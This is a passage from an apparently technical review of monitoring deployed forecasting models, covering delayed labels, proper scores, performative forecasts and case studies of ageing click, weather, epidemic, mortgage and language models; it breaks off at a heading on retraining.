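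A single outlier can set off a chart. In the CUSUM above, a broken meter reading 10 standard deviations from the forecast has an excess of 49.5, over five times the limit. If each excess were capped at 4, an alarm would need at least three bad readings. The team would have to reset K and H by simulating the capped score. A capped score may no longer be proper, which is acceptable for an alarm that compares a model with its own simulated behaviour, but not for choosing between models. Wrong inputs can also cause false alarms. Ebrahim found that one corrupted record in 1,000 raised the false-alarm rate of one standard calibration test from 5% to 12%, while the rate for a test that first pooled the cases into risk groups stayed at 5.6%.

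Methods that track the average since deployment respond slowly to late changes. Suppose the expected loss rises by 0.10 and the tolerance is 0.05. If the rise comes after 100 good cases, the running average takes another 100 cases to reach the tolerance, even without noise, and if it comes after 10,000, the average takes another 10,000. The running-average version of Podkopaev and Ramdas's test has this weakness, as do the intervals of Choe and Ramdas and those of Henzinger and colleagues.

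Restarting the totals helps, and Ebrahim recommends doing so each month or quarter and testing each period on its own. A team can also start a new test at every observation, as the CUSUM does, and accept a guaranteed average run length in place of a lifetime error rate. The run length depends on how often new tests start. In *Which Loans, Not How Many*, Xu (2026) restarts a monitor for mortgage models monthly at the 5% level, which guarantees an average of at least 20 months between false alarms. Hourly restarts at the same level would guarantee only 20 hours. An hourly monitor needs a level of about 0.01% to guarantee an average of a year between false alarms.

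### The price of a general score

A score responds to many kinds of fault, but it can be a slow way of finding any particular one. Suppose normal forecasts have the right spread and the outcomes shift upwards by half a standard deviation. The expected log loss rises by 0.5²/2 = 0.125 nats. Individual log losses have a standard deviation of 0.707 before the shift and 0.866 after it. A one-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power needs

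n = [(1.645 × 0.707 + 0.842 × 0.866) / 0.125]² ≈ 229

independent observations. A test of the mean error itself looks for a shift of 0.5 in a quantity with a standard deviation of 1, and needs only [(1.645 + 0.842)/0.5]² ≈ 25.

The gap widens for smaller faults, because log loss rises with the square of the shift. With a shift of 0.2 standard deviations, the log-loss test needs about 7,900 observations and the direct test about 155.

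The direct test is nearly useless against other faults. If the scatter grows by half and the mean stays right, the log-loss test needs about 16 observations, while the mean error still averages zero however long the operator waits. (The direct test would reject about 14% of the time, but only because it assumes the old scatter.)

The choice of statistic affects the detection delay more than the number of looks does. A bettor who uses the capital rule r(y)/p(y), with a reference that has the correct shift of half a standard deviation, reaches a capital of 20 after about 26 observations on average, close to the 25 that the planned single test needs. But the reference has to resemble the actual fault, and a bettor who guesses the wrong direction will lose capital.

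An operator can therefore run two tests of the mean error, one for each direction, alongside the log-loss chart. Splitting the 5% false-alarm probability equally among the three raises the sample needed to detect the half-standard-deviation bias from 25 to 36, still far below the 229 needed with log loss alone.

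## Monitoring when outcomes arrive late or not at all

Those sample sizes count outcomes, and a forecast can't be scored until its outcome arrives. The wait is about a day for hourly electricity demand. Card issuers learn about most fraud days or weeks later, when customers report charges they don't recognise. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* puts the wait for insurance claims at months to years.

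### The arithmetic of delay

The time between a change and its alarm is the forecast horizon, plus the reporting lag, plus the time it takes to gather enough cases for the test.

Suppose a lender makes 100 loans a day and forecasts a 5% chance that each borrower will default within 30 days. Repayment records take another 5 days to reach the monitoring system. Then the true default rate on new loans rises to 7%. A single one-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power needs

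n = [(1.645 × 0.218 + 0.842 × 0.255) / 0.02]² ≈ 820

loans. (When all the forecasts are 5%, the realised log loss minus its expected value is 2.94 times the gap between the outcome and 0.05, so testing the score is the same as testing the default rate.) The lender makes 820 loans in about 8 days, but the last of those outcomes arrives 35 days later. The alarm therefore comes around day 43, after some 4,300 loans with forecasts that were too low.

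A lender with 1,000 loans a day would get the alarm on day 36, since more data can't shorten the first 35 days. A lender with 10 loans a day would wait 117 days. Clustered defaults would lengthen all of these delays. But a recession would also hit existing borrowers, so the first signs would appear sooner.

*Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) tested the same alarm on a classifier with different outcome delays. The alarm sounded soon after performance began to fall when outcomes were immediate, but it did not sound before the simulation ended when they were delayed by months to years, as is realistic for mental-health outcomes.

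Rolling windows also have to be longer when outcomes arrive late. Prati and de Faria (2026), in *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels*, calculate how long a window must be to contain at least one confirmed case of a rare event. For the lender, 90 loans with known outcomes would include a default 99% of the time. With a 35-day delay, the window has to cover the latest 3,590 loans to include those 90, and a window of the latest 3,000 would contain no complete outcomes.

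### Cases that have not yet resolved

A default is known on the day it happens, while a good loan is known to be good only after 30 days. Scoring each loan as soon as its outcome is known would shorten the wait, but every scored loan issued in the last 30 days would be a default.

Ignoring the reporting lag, suppose the forecasts are right, defaults are spread evenly over the 30 days, and the lender scores every resolved loan from the past 60 days. The older 3,000 loans contribute 150 defaults and 2,850 repayments, while the newer 3,000 contribute about 75 defaults and no repayments. The apparent default rate is therefore 7.3% instead of 5%, and the average log loss is 0.267 instead of 0.199, about a third higher.

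According to Prati and de Faria, the average over resolved cases is biased if the delay depends on the outcome or the model's decision, and otherwise it is only out of date.

Taggart, Loveday and Louis (2026), in *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring*, show the bias with forecasts of when a product will fail. They simulated 10,000 products that lasted six months on average. The best forecaster knew most of each product's lifetime in advance and gave the correct distribution for the rest. A pessimist had the same information but expected the remaining part to be half as long. Average CRPS over all products, where lower is better, was 0.495 months for the best forecaster and 0.576 for the pessimist. When they scored only the 21% of products that had failed by month four, the pessimist did better, with 0.237 against 0.315. As with reviews that cover only incidents,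 choosing cases by their outcome rewards a forecast that leaves out the possibility of failure after month four.

The operator can fix this by cutting off both the forecast and the outcome at a fixed time τ. The outcome becomes the failure time or τ, whichever comes first, and any forecast probability beyond τ is assigned to τ. At time τ the operator knows this shortened outcome for every case, so any strictly proper score can be used as usual. Using the CRPS this way gives the threshold-weighted CRPS, with a weight of 1 before τ and 0 after it.

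A product still working at τ contributes the integral of F(x)² from 0 to τ to the score. The log loss is −ln f(y) if the event happened before τ and −ln(1 − F(τ)) if it didn't. With τ at six months, the threshold-weighted CRPS correctly ranked the best forecaster (0.232) ahead of the pessimist (0.275).

One published variant makes only half of the repair. It uses the full CRPS for products that have failed and the integral of F(x)² up to τ for the rest. Taggart and colleagues found that the pessimist still ranked first under this score.

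The lender can use this idea to get an earlier alarm if the model forecasts when defaults will happen, not only whether they will. The lender scores the forecast chance of default within 10 days for every loan that is at least 10 days old. Only a third of the defaults happen in that period, so the same test needs about 2,570 loans instead of 820.

| Loans per day | Alarm when scoring at 30 days | Alarm when scoring at 10 days |
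|---|---|---|
| 10 | day 117 | day 272 |
| 100 | day 43 | day 41 |
| 1,000 | day 36 | day 18 |

Early scoring helps only lenders with many loans, and it misses a change that affects only late defaults. The choice of τ can also change which of two imperfect forecasters ranks higher. Taggart and colleagues prove that no proper score can evaluate a forecast early if it states only the expected time, because that expectation depends on what happens after τ. Quantile forecasts don't have this problem.

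Unresolved cases can make up most of the record. Taggart and colleagues compared two Australian systems that forecast when a river will first pass a flood level, up to 168 hours ahead. At over 81% of the 665 forecast times, the river did not reach even the minor flood level within that horizon. They could still use all the forecasts by scoring them with the threshold-weighted CRPS. One system scored 3.29 hours and the other 3.74.

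### When only a few outcomes are available

Sometimes outcomes are expensive rather than late, for example when a specialist has to check each case. Machine-learning papers call a recorded outcome a label. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, combine a few true labels with many synthetic ones, which a second model guesses from the inputs. At each step they estimate the deployed model's average loss as

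η × (average synthetic loss on unlabelled cases) + average of (true loss − η × synthetic loss) on labelled cases.

A synthetic loss is the deployed model's loss against the guessed label, and η controls how much the estimate relies on the guesses. Suppose η is 1 and the synthetic Brier score averages 0.10 over 1,500 unlabelled cases. On 100 labelled cases, the synthetic score is 0.11 and the true score is 0.14. The synthetic score is 0.03 too low on the labelled cases, so the estimate is 0.10 + 0.03 = 0.13.

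The estimate is correct on average even when the guesses are bad, because the two synthetic terms cancel, and good guesses reduce its variance. With the best choice of η, the formula implies that the variance is 1 − ρ²/(1 + n/N) times that of an estimate from the labelled cases alone, where ρ is the correlation between true and synthetic losses, n the number of labelled cases and N the number of unlabelled ones. With one labelled case for every 15 unlabelled ones, a correlation of 0.75 roughly halves the variance. If the correlation is zero, the best η is zero and the estimate uses only the labelled cases.

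The alarm rule comes from the confidence-sequence test of Podkopaev and Ramdas, with this estimate in place of the plain average loss. The guarantee on false alarms needs no assumption about the quality of the guesses but, like the original test, requires bounded losses, here between 0 and 1. The estimate can range from −η to 1 + η, and this wider range loosens the bound, so weak guesses can delay an alarm.

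Zhang and colleagues tested the method with one labelled and 15 unlabelled cases per step and a total false-alarm probability of 25%. In the first experiment, they gradually added noise to an image classifier's inputs and used a larger network to guess the labels. The average loss passed the limit at step 600. The combined method raised an alarm at about step 760 and a monitor using only the true labels did so at about step 800, while a monitor with no labels raised none during the experiment. In the second experiment, a small language model began to receive harder questions at step 200, and its average loss passed the limit at step 280. The alarm came at about step 500 with synthetic labels and 530 without them. Using GPT-4.1 to guess the labels and adjusting η over time brought the alarm forward to about step 450. Synthetic labels usefully shortened the delay between the loss passing the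 limit and the alarm, but most of that delay remained.

The labelled cases also have to be a random sample of current cases. Late labels don't qualify because they describe earlier cases, and neither do labels that are available only for some of the model's decisions. For example, a lender never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid. Prati and de Faria point out that no correction for that group can be checked unless the lender approves or audits some of them at random. *Incremental Uncertainty-aware Performance Monitoring with Active Labeling Intervention* (2025) proposes spending a small labelling budget on the cases that add the most uncertainty to the estimate. This uses the budget well, but a plain average over those cases would be biased.

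### When there are no outcomes at all

Until the true labels arrive, Prati and de Faria use the model's own probabilities in their place, recalibrated on earlier outcomes. The error in this provisional estimate depends on how well calibrated the probabilities are. In the lender's example, a 5% forecast has an expected log loss of 0.199. If the default rate rises to 7%, the actual average loss rises to 0.257, but the expected loss stays at 0.199 because it is calculated from the forecast alone. The realised-minus-expected check needs outcomes to calculate the realised score.

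Some monitoring software estimates accuracy from a model's stated confidence. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* notes that such estimates usually become too optimistic when the relation between inputs and outcomes changes, which is when the operator most needs them.

Using a second model doesn't solve this. If borrowers start to default more often while the inputs stay the same, anything calculated from the inputs and forecasts also stays the same. Detecting the change therefore requires outcomes or an assumption that rules out either the change or its absence. In the paper's simulations on about 590,000 card transactions, a combination of label-free signals detected every shift that changed the inputs but missed the shift that changed only how the inputs related to fraud.

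Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, train a second model to predict the size of the first model's error from the inputs. The predictions can be crude, because the method only uses them to separate large errors from small ones. They flag cases whose predicted error exceeds a threshold, which they choose on labelled data from before deployment so that at most 20% of the flagged cases really have small errors.

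Suppose that 20% of the original cases had large errors and the method flagged 18% of all cases, 15% that had large errors and 3% that did not. After deployment it flags 26%. If wrong flags still make up at most 3% of all cases, at least 23% of cases now have large errors, more than the original 20%. The actual test adds margins for sampling error that remain valid each time the data are checked.

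The assumption is that wrongly flagged cases are, on average, no more common than before. This held in about half of Amoukou and colleagues' experiments. In the other half, the increase was often below one percentage point, so the false-alarm guarantee was only approximate.

They preferred a more sensitive version, which compares the 23% with the 15% that the method originally flagged correctly. Adding the 3% back to both sides shows that this is the same as checking whether the flagged share has risen from 18%. This version therefore monitors inputs, and it detects only a shift towards cases the first model used to get wrong.

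This worked fairly well when the inputs changed. When the researchers withheld groups of cases from training and then put them back, the test caught 83% of the harmful shifts, and 11% of its alarms were false. Averaging the predicted errors caught 67%, with 41% of alarms false. The researchers also trained income models on one US state's 2014 census data and applied them to other states and years. The test caught 48% of those harmful shifts, and only 2% of its alarms were false. Like any input monitor, it misses changes that don't affect the inputs.

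Other label-free methods make different assumptions. *Estimating calibration error under label shift without labels* (2023) estimates miscalibration by assuming that class frequencies may have changed but cases within each class look the same as before. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) looks for disagreement between plausible models, and its guarantees also hold only under stated assumptions. An operator can use these methods as early warnings, but should still collect a small random sample of true outcomes to check them.

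### When people act on the forecast

Suppose a forecast gives an 80% chance that a river will flood a town's homes, and the town puts up barriers that cut the chance to 10%. The forecast's expected Brier score is then 0.58, compared with 0.16 if the town had done nothing and the forecast had been right. On a chart of these scores, the model would appear to be failing even though the warning worked. The easiest solution is to score something that the response doesn't affect. Barriers hardly change the river's height, so the operator can score the forecast of that instead.

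Where no such quantity exists, the forecast may be impossible to get right. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives a simplified example in which officials impose social distancing whenever the forecast chance of many Covid-19 cases exceeds 50%. Distancing always prevents the wave, and without it the wave always comes, so every forecast is wrong. The true chance of a wave is 0% after any forecast above 50% and 100% after any other forecast.

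They propose forecasting the outcome separately for each possible action and scoring the forecast for the action that people took. In the example, the correct forecasts are that a wave is certain without distancing and will not happen with it. This works when the forecast affects the outcome only through the action, and nothing else influences both the action and the outcome.

An ordinary proper score can favour dishonest forecasts when the forecasts determine which outcomes are observed. Suppose a firm runs whichever of two campaigns has the higher forecast chance of a sale, and the true chances are 50% and 25%. If the forecaster is honest, the firm runs the first campaign and the expected Brier score is 0.25. If the forecaster claims that the first has only a 20% chance, the firm runs the second and the expected score improves to 0.19. The false forecast goes undetected because the first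 campaign never runs. Boeken and colleagues prove that classical proper scores can't prevent this in general. A team that chooses between versions of a model by their live scores could therefore select one that steers decisions towards predictable cases.

The gain comes from the lower entropy of the second campaign, so one solution is to score only the divergence. For the Brier score, Boeken and colleagues estimate it for each action by

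(f − p)² − f(1 − f)/(n − 1),

where p is the forecast, f the observed frequency and n the number of cases with that action. If the forecast is 20% and 15 of 50 cases end in a sale, the estimate is 0.01 − 0.0043 = 0.0057. This is the reliability component of Murphy's split with its small-sample bias removed.

Treated patients raise a similar difficulty. A hospital model may predict what would happen without extra treatment, but clinicians treat many of the patients it marks as high-risk, so nobody sees what would have happened to them otherwise. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2022) examines what can be learned from the untreated patients. An average score over them is biased because they are mostly low-risk and because the mix changes as clinicians' trust in the model changes. Calibration at a given forecast level can still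 be informative under either of two conditions.

One condition is that, among patients with the same forecast, treatment is unrelated to what would have happened without it. If clinicians treat a random half of the patients with a 30% forecast, 30% of the other half should have the event. The alternative is that clinicians pick out the sicker patients but do so consistently. The untreated patients with a 30% forecast might then have the event 20% of the time every year, and a rise to 25% would still reflect a real change of about five points. Either condition can also hold after accounting for other recorded factors that influence treatment.

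Feng and colleagues simulated clinicians who treated nearly everyone with a predicted risk above 50%. When the true risks changed most among high-risk patients, the alarm came much later than with clinicians who ignored the model, because few of the affected patients went untreated. In another simulation, the clinicians changed how they chose patients just as the model began to fail, and the test's power fell by 30%. Feng and colleagues mention the option of withholding recommendations for some randomly chosen patients, where this is ethical. *Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms* (2023) argues that the monitored quantity in such cases has to be defined in terms of cause and effect.

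### When outcomes change after scoring

Some outcomes arrive on time but change later. Statistical agencies revise their first estimates of economic output for years, and grid operators replace provisional meter readings with settled ones.

Suppose the demand forecasts are right for the settled readings, with a standard deviation of 1,000 MW, and the provisional readings contain an additional error of 500 MW. The expected CRPS is 564 MW against settled readings and 633 MW against provisional ones. If the operator always scores against the latest available figures, the most recent weeks will look about 12% worse than the rest of the chart until the revisions arrive, so each new month will look like the start of a decline.

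When outcome figures are revised, it is better to score every forecast against a figure of the same age, such as the reading as it stood 30 days after the event. Waiting for that reading adds 30 days to the reporting lag, so an operator may want two records, an early one for alarms and a settled one for reporting accuracy. Each needs its own baseline. The team also has to store every version of the outcome with its date, or nobody will be able to reconstruct which data the monitor had when it raised an alarm.

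Revisions also cause a problem for anytime-valid tests, whose guarantees apply to outcomes in the order they arrived. If someone overwrites old outcomes and recalculates the evidence, the stated false-alarm probability no longer applies, so the alarm should keep using the outcomes it first received. An ordinary running average can handle revisions if the system stores each score, because it can then subtract the old score and add the new one. Prati and de Faria do the same with their provisional labels, storing the value they used so that the later correction removes exactly that amount.

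## Score records of ageing models in operation

The best records of how models score as they age come from fields where outcomes are known quickly. An advertising platform finds out within minutes whether a user clicked, and a weather service can check a five-day forecast after five days.

### Click prediction

Advertising platforms forecast the chance that a user will click on an ad to rank ads and set bids. They usually grade these forecasts by normalised entropy, which is the average log loss divided by the log loss of always forecasting the sample's average click rate. Lower is better, and a value of 1 means the model does no better than that constant forecast. The denominator is the uncertainty component of log loss, so 1 minus the normalised entropy is a skill score.

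Dividing by the uncertainty removes much, but not all, of the effect of a changing click rate. Suppose half of the ads shown have a 1% chance of a click, the other half have a 3% chance, and the model forecasts both correctly. Its normalised entropy is 0.973. If the 3% ads fall to a tenth of the total, the normalised entropy rises about 1%, to 0.983, although every forecast is still correct.

*Practical Lessons from Predicting Clicks on Ads at Facebook* (2014) describes a system that served over 750 million daily users and more than a million advertisers. The researchers trained models on one day of data and scored them on each of the next six days. Normalised entropy got worse as the delay grew, and they estimated that training daily instead of weekly would lower it by about 1%. Each delay fell on a different day of the week, so differences between weekdays could explain some of the pattern.

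That study's measure, normalised entropy, is still in use. *Memento* (2026), on Meta's advertising models, trains on about 50 billion examples and reports it on the next billion or so.

In *X-split Argus*, Ploshkin, Stepanov and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of model freshness in a current system that handles roughly a hundred thousand ad requests a second. Their model compresses a user's long history into a few stored vectors and combines them with recent events. They fixed the model's weights but kept the users' histories up to date, and scored the model on single days that began zero to four days after its last training event. Its advantage over the production system shrank by about 0.05 percentage points of normalised entropy per day.

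The whole advantage was 0.81% (0.7146 against 0.7204). If the decline stayed linear, the advantage would disappear after about 16 days, but four days of data are too few to establish a linear decline. A loss of 0.05% in one day is below the 0.1% that Ploshkin and colleagues call statistically significant on their three-day test set. Small changes in this score can still have large commercial effects. In a seven-day live experiment, the new model brought 2.96% more clicks and 4.65% more conversion value for advertisers than the production system.

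The same-day comparison accounts for some days being harder to forecast than others, but if the production system improved during the test, the new model would appear to be ageing.

*Long-History User Transformers for Real-Time Ad Ranking* (Ovchinnikov, Smirnov et al., 2026) tests a much longer delay at the Russian internet company Yandex. A large encoder summarises each user's history offline and stores the result. A smaller model combines this summary with recent events to forecast clicks, and a ranking model uses that forecast alongside about 1,000 other inputs. The paper reports the resulting fall in log loss divided by the number of clicks, in percent, so the score isn't a normalised entropy.

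A six-month-old encoder reduced the gain by 3.40 points. Versions of the system gained 11.7 to 15 points on the same kind of ads, so the encoder's age removed roughly a quarter of the benefit. Five-day-old summaries reduced the gain by only 0.38 points, perhaps because the training data already included a simulated two-day lag.

Ovchinnikov and colleagues conclude that regular retraining matters much more than refreshing the summaries often. But they compared a six-month-old encoder with summaries up to five days old. Per day, the stale summaries worsened the score about four times as much as the stale encoder, and the test didn't include older summaries.

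The scores also worsened at different rates in the two recent records. At a click rate of 2%, a loss of 3.40 points corresponds to about 0.007 in normalised entropy. A loss of 0.05% a day, as in the first system, would add up to about nine times as much over six months. One possible reason is that the decline levels off after the first days. Another likely reason is that the Yandex test aged only one input to the ranking model, while the other test aged a whole model.

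### Weather forecasts

ECMWF summarises the quality of its ensemble in a headline score measured in days. *Lead time of continuous ranked probability skill score (CRPSS)* charts this score, which is how far ahead the ensemble can forecast the temperature about 1.5 km above sea level before its skill relative to the climatological distribution falls to 25%.

The threshold matters when reading old charts. *ECMWF's forecast performance* (Haiden, 2024) plotted the same score with a threshold of 50%, which the forecasts reach at a shorter lead time, and marked a new high point. A reader comparing that figure with the 25% chart would see a jump of several days caused only by the difference in threshold.

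ECMWF regularly upgrades its physics-based system rather than leaving it frozen. Haiden and colleagues report that the proportion of its five-day temperature forecasts with a CRPS above 5 degrees fell from about 7% to 3% over 20 years. The headline score has been fairly flat more recently. In September 2025 they described its 12-month running mean only as "consistently high", for both Europe and the northern hemisphere outside the tropics.

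The November 2024 upgrade barely shows in scores measured against climatology, although Haiden and Chevallier's *Forecast performance 2025* reports a gain of several percent outside the tropics, the largest improvement in upper-air ensemble scores from a single upgrade since 2011. The gain is much clearer when the reference is ERA5 forecasts, which come from a frozen version of the system. Against that reference, the five-day forecasts reached their best level so far. The ten-day scores rose from a recent dip and varied more from year to year.

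The weather and the 12-month averaging probably hid the gain in the headline score.

ERA5 forecasts show that a frozen model need not get worse over time, because the equations behind these forecasts describe the atmosphere as well now as when ECMWF froze them. Machine-learned weather models learn their rules from past data, so their score records are more useful for studying ageing.

ECMWF's machine-learned ensemble, AIFS ENS, went into operation on 1 July 2025. Haiden and Chevallier compared its CRPS for temperature near the ground with that of the physics-based ensemble between August 2025 and February 2026. Across most variables, the machine-learned forecasts typically had errors 5% to 15% lower several days ahead. According to ECMWF, the second version of AIFS ENS was trained on data for 1979 to 2022 and then adjusted to operational data for 2018 to 2024, one more year of data than the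 first version had. The first version's data therefore presumably ended in 2023, about two years before the period of the comparison.

Some signs of ageing have appeared nonetheless. Haiden and colleagues note that the lead of machine-learned forecasts over physics-based ones tends to shrink unless the models are trained on more recent data. Their evidence comes from scoring single forecasts, on which the machine-learned models led by about a third of a day. One older model, Huawei's Pangu-Weather, had already fallen slightly behind the physics-based forecast. In October 2025, ECMWF's technical advisers also noted a small drop in the skill of several machine-learned models over 12 months.

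The physics-based system improved a lot in November 2024, so a shrinking gap between it and the learned models doesn't prove that the learned models got worse. The drop in the learned models' own skill is better evidence, but a single year of harder weather could explain it.

Changes in input data have caused clearer damage than age. AIFS starts each forecast from the physics-based system's estimate of the current weather, so upgrading that system changes AIFS's inputs. In slides on its machine-learned models, ECMWF (2026) reports that the single-forecast version did very well at first, then began to produce blobs of rain far from any real weather system. One cause was a change in initial soil moisture after the physics-based system was upgraded.

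The first version of AIFS ENS also did worse in tests that started from the output of the next upgrade. ECMWF therefore fine-tuned the second version partly on test data from the new system and switched to both on 12 May 2026. Scorecards for January to March 2026 compare the second version's forecasts from the old and new starting conditions. Also on 12 May, ECMWF stopped running several outside models, including Pangu-Weather and Google DeepMind's GraphCast, which ended a useful record of learned models left to age.

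### Epidemic forecast hubs

In the United States, forecast hubs for COVID-19 and influenza collect forecasts from many research teams every week and grade them with the weighted interval score, which approximates the CRPS for forecasts stored as quantiles. To adjust for how hard the counts are to forecast, the hubs divide each model's score by that of a baseline that carries the latest count forward. A ratio below 1 means that the model beats the baseline.

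Teams forecasting COVID-19 deaths could revise their forecasts every week, so a model's age in the usual sense explains little of its error. *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality in the United States* (Cramer et al., 2022) found that two thirds of 27 models beat a baseline model between April 2020 and October 2021. An ensemble of the submitted forecasts was the most consistently accurate. Errors 20 weeks ahead were three to five times as large as errors one week ahead.

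*Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* (Lopez et al., 2024) evaluated weekly case forecasts from 24 teams. Most beat the baseline overall, but the scores were worst when the epidemic changed quickly. During the growth phases of the winter 2020, Delta and Omicron waves, fewer than half of the outcomes fell inside the 95% intervals.

Influenza forecasts show the same difficulty. *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons* (Mathis et al., 2024) scored forecasts of hospital admissions one to four weeks ahead. Six of 23 models beat the baseline in the first season and 12 of 18 in the second. The ensemble ranked second and then fifth, and it performed worse when admissions changed rapidly. Better modelling alone can't explain the difference between the seasons, because the participating teams and the course of the epidemic both changed.

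The baseline's score depends on the stage of the wave. Suppose admissions have been growing by 30% a week and now stand at 1,000. A model that extends the trend forecasts 1,300, and the baseline forecasts 1,000. Neither forecast has any spread, so the weighted interval score equals the absolute error. If growth continues at the same rate, the model scores 0 and the baseline 300. If the wave turns and admissions fall to 900, the model scores 400 and the baseline 100. The ratio of the model's score to the baseline's can therefore jump from 0 to 4 in a week without any change to the model.

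Refitting that week would have helped little, since the data contained no decline to learn from. An operator can still report scores separately for growth, peak and decline to explain past performance. But the phases depend on the outcomes, so a worse forecaster can score better within a phase, as can also happen when only extreme events are scored.

### Mortgages and a frozen risk model

The most detailed comparison of frozen and refitted models comes from credit. Xu used monthly records up to 2025 for 1.3 million mortgages from the US housing finance company Freddie Mac, covering 69.3 million loan-months. The models forecast the chance that a borrower will repay the whole loan ahead of schedule in a given month, usually by refinancing. Through 2015 this happened in about 1.5% of loan-months.

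One model, which Xu calls "maintained", was retrained every January on the previous ten years of data. Others were frozen at the end of 2003, 2009 or another year. The monitors tracked a sample of 20,000 loans each month. The development period ran from January 2004 to December 2015, and the holdout from January 2016 to August 2025.

Lenders often track a model's AUC, the probability that a loan that prepays has a higher forecast than one that doesn't. The AUC isn't a proper score for the probabilities because it depends only on how the forecasts are ranked. If a fault doubled the log-odds of every forecast, the AUC would stay the same, but the probabilities would become badly overconfident.

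The calibration slope does respond to this fault. It measures how much the actual log-odds of prepayment rise when the stated log-odds rise by one unit. The slope should be 1, and a lower value means the forecasts are too spread out. For 2001 to 2003, before monitoring began, Xu estimated a slope of 0.759 for the refitted model.

Xu then simulated how much the monthly AUC would move if the slope never changed. The simulation kept each month's real loans and number of prepayments, and drew which loans prepaid using the fixed slope of 0.759. The simulated records reproduced 78% of the variance of the refitted model's monthly AUC in the development period (95% interval 57% to 100%) and 70% in the holdout (48% to 100%). Most of the month-to-month movement in the AUC therefore probably came from chance and from changes in the mix of loans and the number of prepayments. With a slope of 1, the simulated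 records reproduced 90% and 86% of the variance.

For the model frozen in 2003, the fixed slope reproduced only 60% of the variance, so a real change could account for more of it. But for the model frozen in 2015, the artificial AUC records varied almost three times as much as the real one, which would be unexpected if frozen models simply became more erratic with age.

Three monitors tested for more specific changes. The first tested whether the overall level of prepayments had moved away from the forecasts by more than 0.10 in log-odds. The second tested for a change in the slope in either direction. The third tested whether the slope had fallen below 0.646, and it gave only one alarm, in May 2007, for a simpler logistic model. The table gives the first alarms of the other two monitors.

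| Model | Monitoring began | Level alarm | Slope-change alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refitted every January | January 2004 | January 2004 | January 2005, upward |
| Frozen in 2003 | January 2004 | January 2004 | March 2005, downward |
| Simpler logistic model | January 2004 | January 2004 | March 2006, downward |
| Frozen in 2009 | January 2010 | January 2010 | August 2011, downward |
| Frozen in 2015 | January 2016 | January 2018 | April 2018, downward |
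| Refitted every January, new run | January 2016 | January 2018 | August 2019, upward |

In the table, every slope alarm for a frozen model was downward and came 14 to 27 months after monitoring began. The refitted model's slope alarms were upward. This pattern suggests that models go stale and that refitting prevents it, but several details weaken the evidence.

The upward alarm in January 2005 coincided with the first refit after monitoring began, which could itself have changed the scale of the forecasts. For the August 2019 alarm, the average fitted slope was lower from the alarm onwards than before it, the opposite of the change the alarm signalled. Any single alarm is unlikely to be due to chance, because in simulations with a constant slope the rule gave a false alarm in about 6% of runs of the refitted model in the development period and in under 2% of runs of the model frozen in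 2015.

Before downloading the loan data, Xu had also registered a prediction that a test for a low slope would give an alarm for the frozen models but not for the refitted one. The prediction held in the development period, but in the holdout the test gave no alarm for either model. Only the separate slope-change rule gave an alarm for the model frozen in 2015.

The level alarms are a poor guide to a model's age. In the holdout, both models triggered their first alarm in January 2018, and the monitor was above its threshold in 69 of 116 months for the refitted model and 70 for the frozen one. Yearly refitting evidently couldn't keep up with the swings in refinancing. The slope may vary with interest rates too, since the refitted model's monthly slope had a correlation of −0.36 with the earlier mortgage rate, compared with 0.02 in simulations with a constant slope.

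Xu doesn't report log loss over time, but the slopes allow a rough estimate of how much the fault raises it. Suppose a model with a slope of 0.76 is right about a loan with a 1.5% chance of prepaying. If it gives another loan a 5% chance, the true chance is 3.8%. The 5% forecast then has an expected log loss about 1% higher than the correct forecast. A rise that small would be hard to detect, because the score also moves with every refinancing wave.

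In a simulation in the paper, Xu set the threshold of each monitor to give about 5% false alarms when the slope was 0.646. When the slope fell from 1 to 0.55 over a year while the number of prepayments stayed the same, the monitor based on a proper score gave an alarm in only 2% of runs. When prepayments became more common and the slope didn't change, it gave an alarm in every run. A CUSUM chart of the forecasts themselves detected the fall in slope in every run, after a median of 16 months, but it also reacted to most of the harmless changes.

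### Language models on later text

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), so log loss is both its usual training objective and an easy score to compute on new text. Papers often report perplexity, the exponential of the average log loss per token. A 5% increase in perplexity corresponds to an increase of about 0.05 nats per token in log loss.

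In *Mind the Gap*, Lazaridou and colleagues (2021) trained language models on text up to a cut-off date and scored them on text from later years. These models did worse than similar models whose training data covered the test period, and the gap was wider for later text. Larger models had the same problem, but updating a model with new text reduced it. The models were Transformer-XLs, far smaller than current ones, so the size of the effect is weak evidence of how much models in use in 2026 degrade.

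The control models are essential to this result, because one year's articles may be harder to predict than another's, for instance if they contain more numbers and names. Like a shadow model, a control must not have been trained on the test articles.

### Where the records agree and conflict

The measured effects of age are mostly small next to the ordinary variation in scores. A week's delay worsened Facebook's normalised entropy by about 1%, and machine-learned weather models are still ahead after two years, though by less. The clearest results come from scoring two models on the same cases, as Ploshkin and colleagues and ECMWF did. Where researchers tracked one model's raw scores, as with the AUC of the mortgage models, most of the change had causes other than age.

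The records give conflicting evidence on how quickly models age and whether calendar age is the right measure. Click models perform worse within days, while frozen mortgage models took one to two years to trigger an alarm. The gap is partly due to data volume, since an ad system records more outcomes in an hour than the mortgage monitors did in a month. People's interests and the available ads also change daily, while borrowers' reasons for refinancing change more slowly.

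The records also conflict on the value of refitting. Daily updates are plausibly worthwhile in advertising, and newer data seems to help learned weather models. Yearly refits kept the mortgage model's slope from falling but didn't stop its level from drifting, and epidemic forecasts still failed at turning points despite weekly updates. Refitting works when recent data already contain the new pattern and the pattern lasts until the next refit. The blobs of rain in AIFS forecasts are a different case, because a change in another system's output spoiled the forecasts soon after the model entered service.

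## Deciding when to retrain

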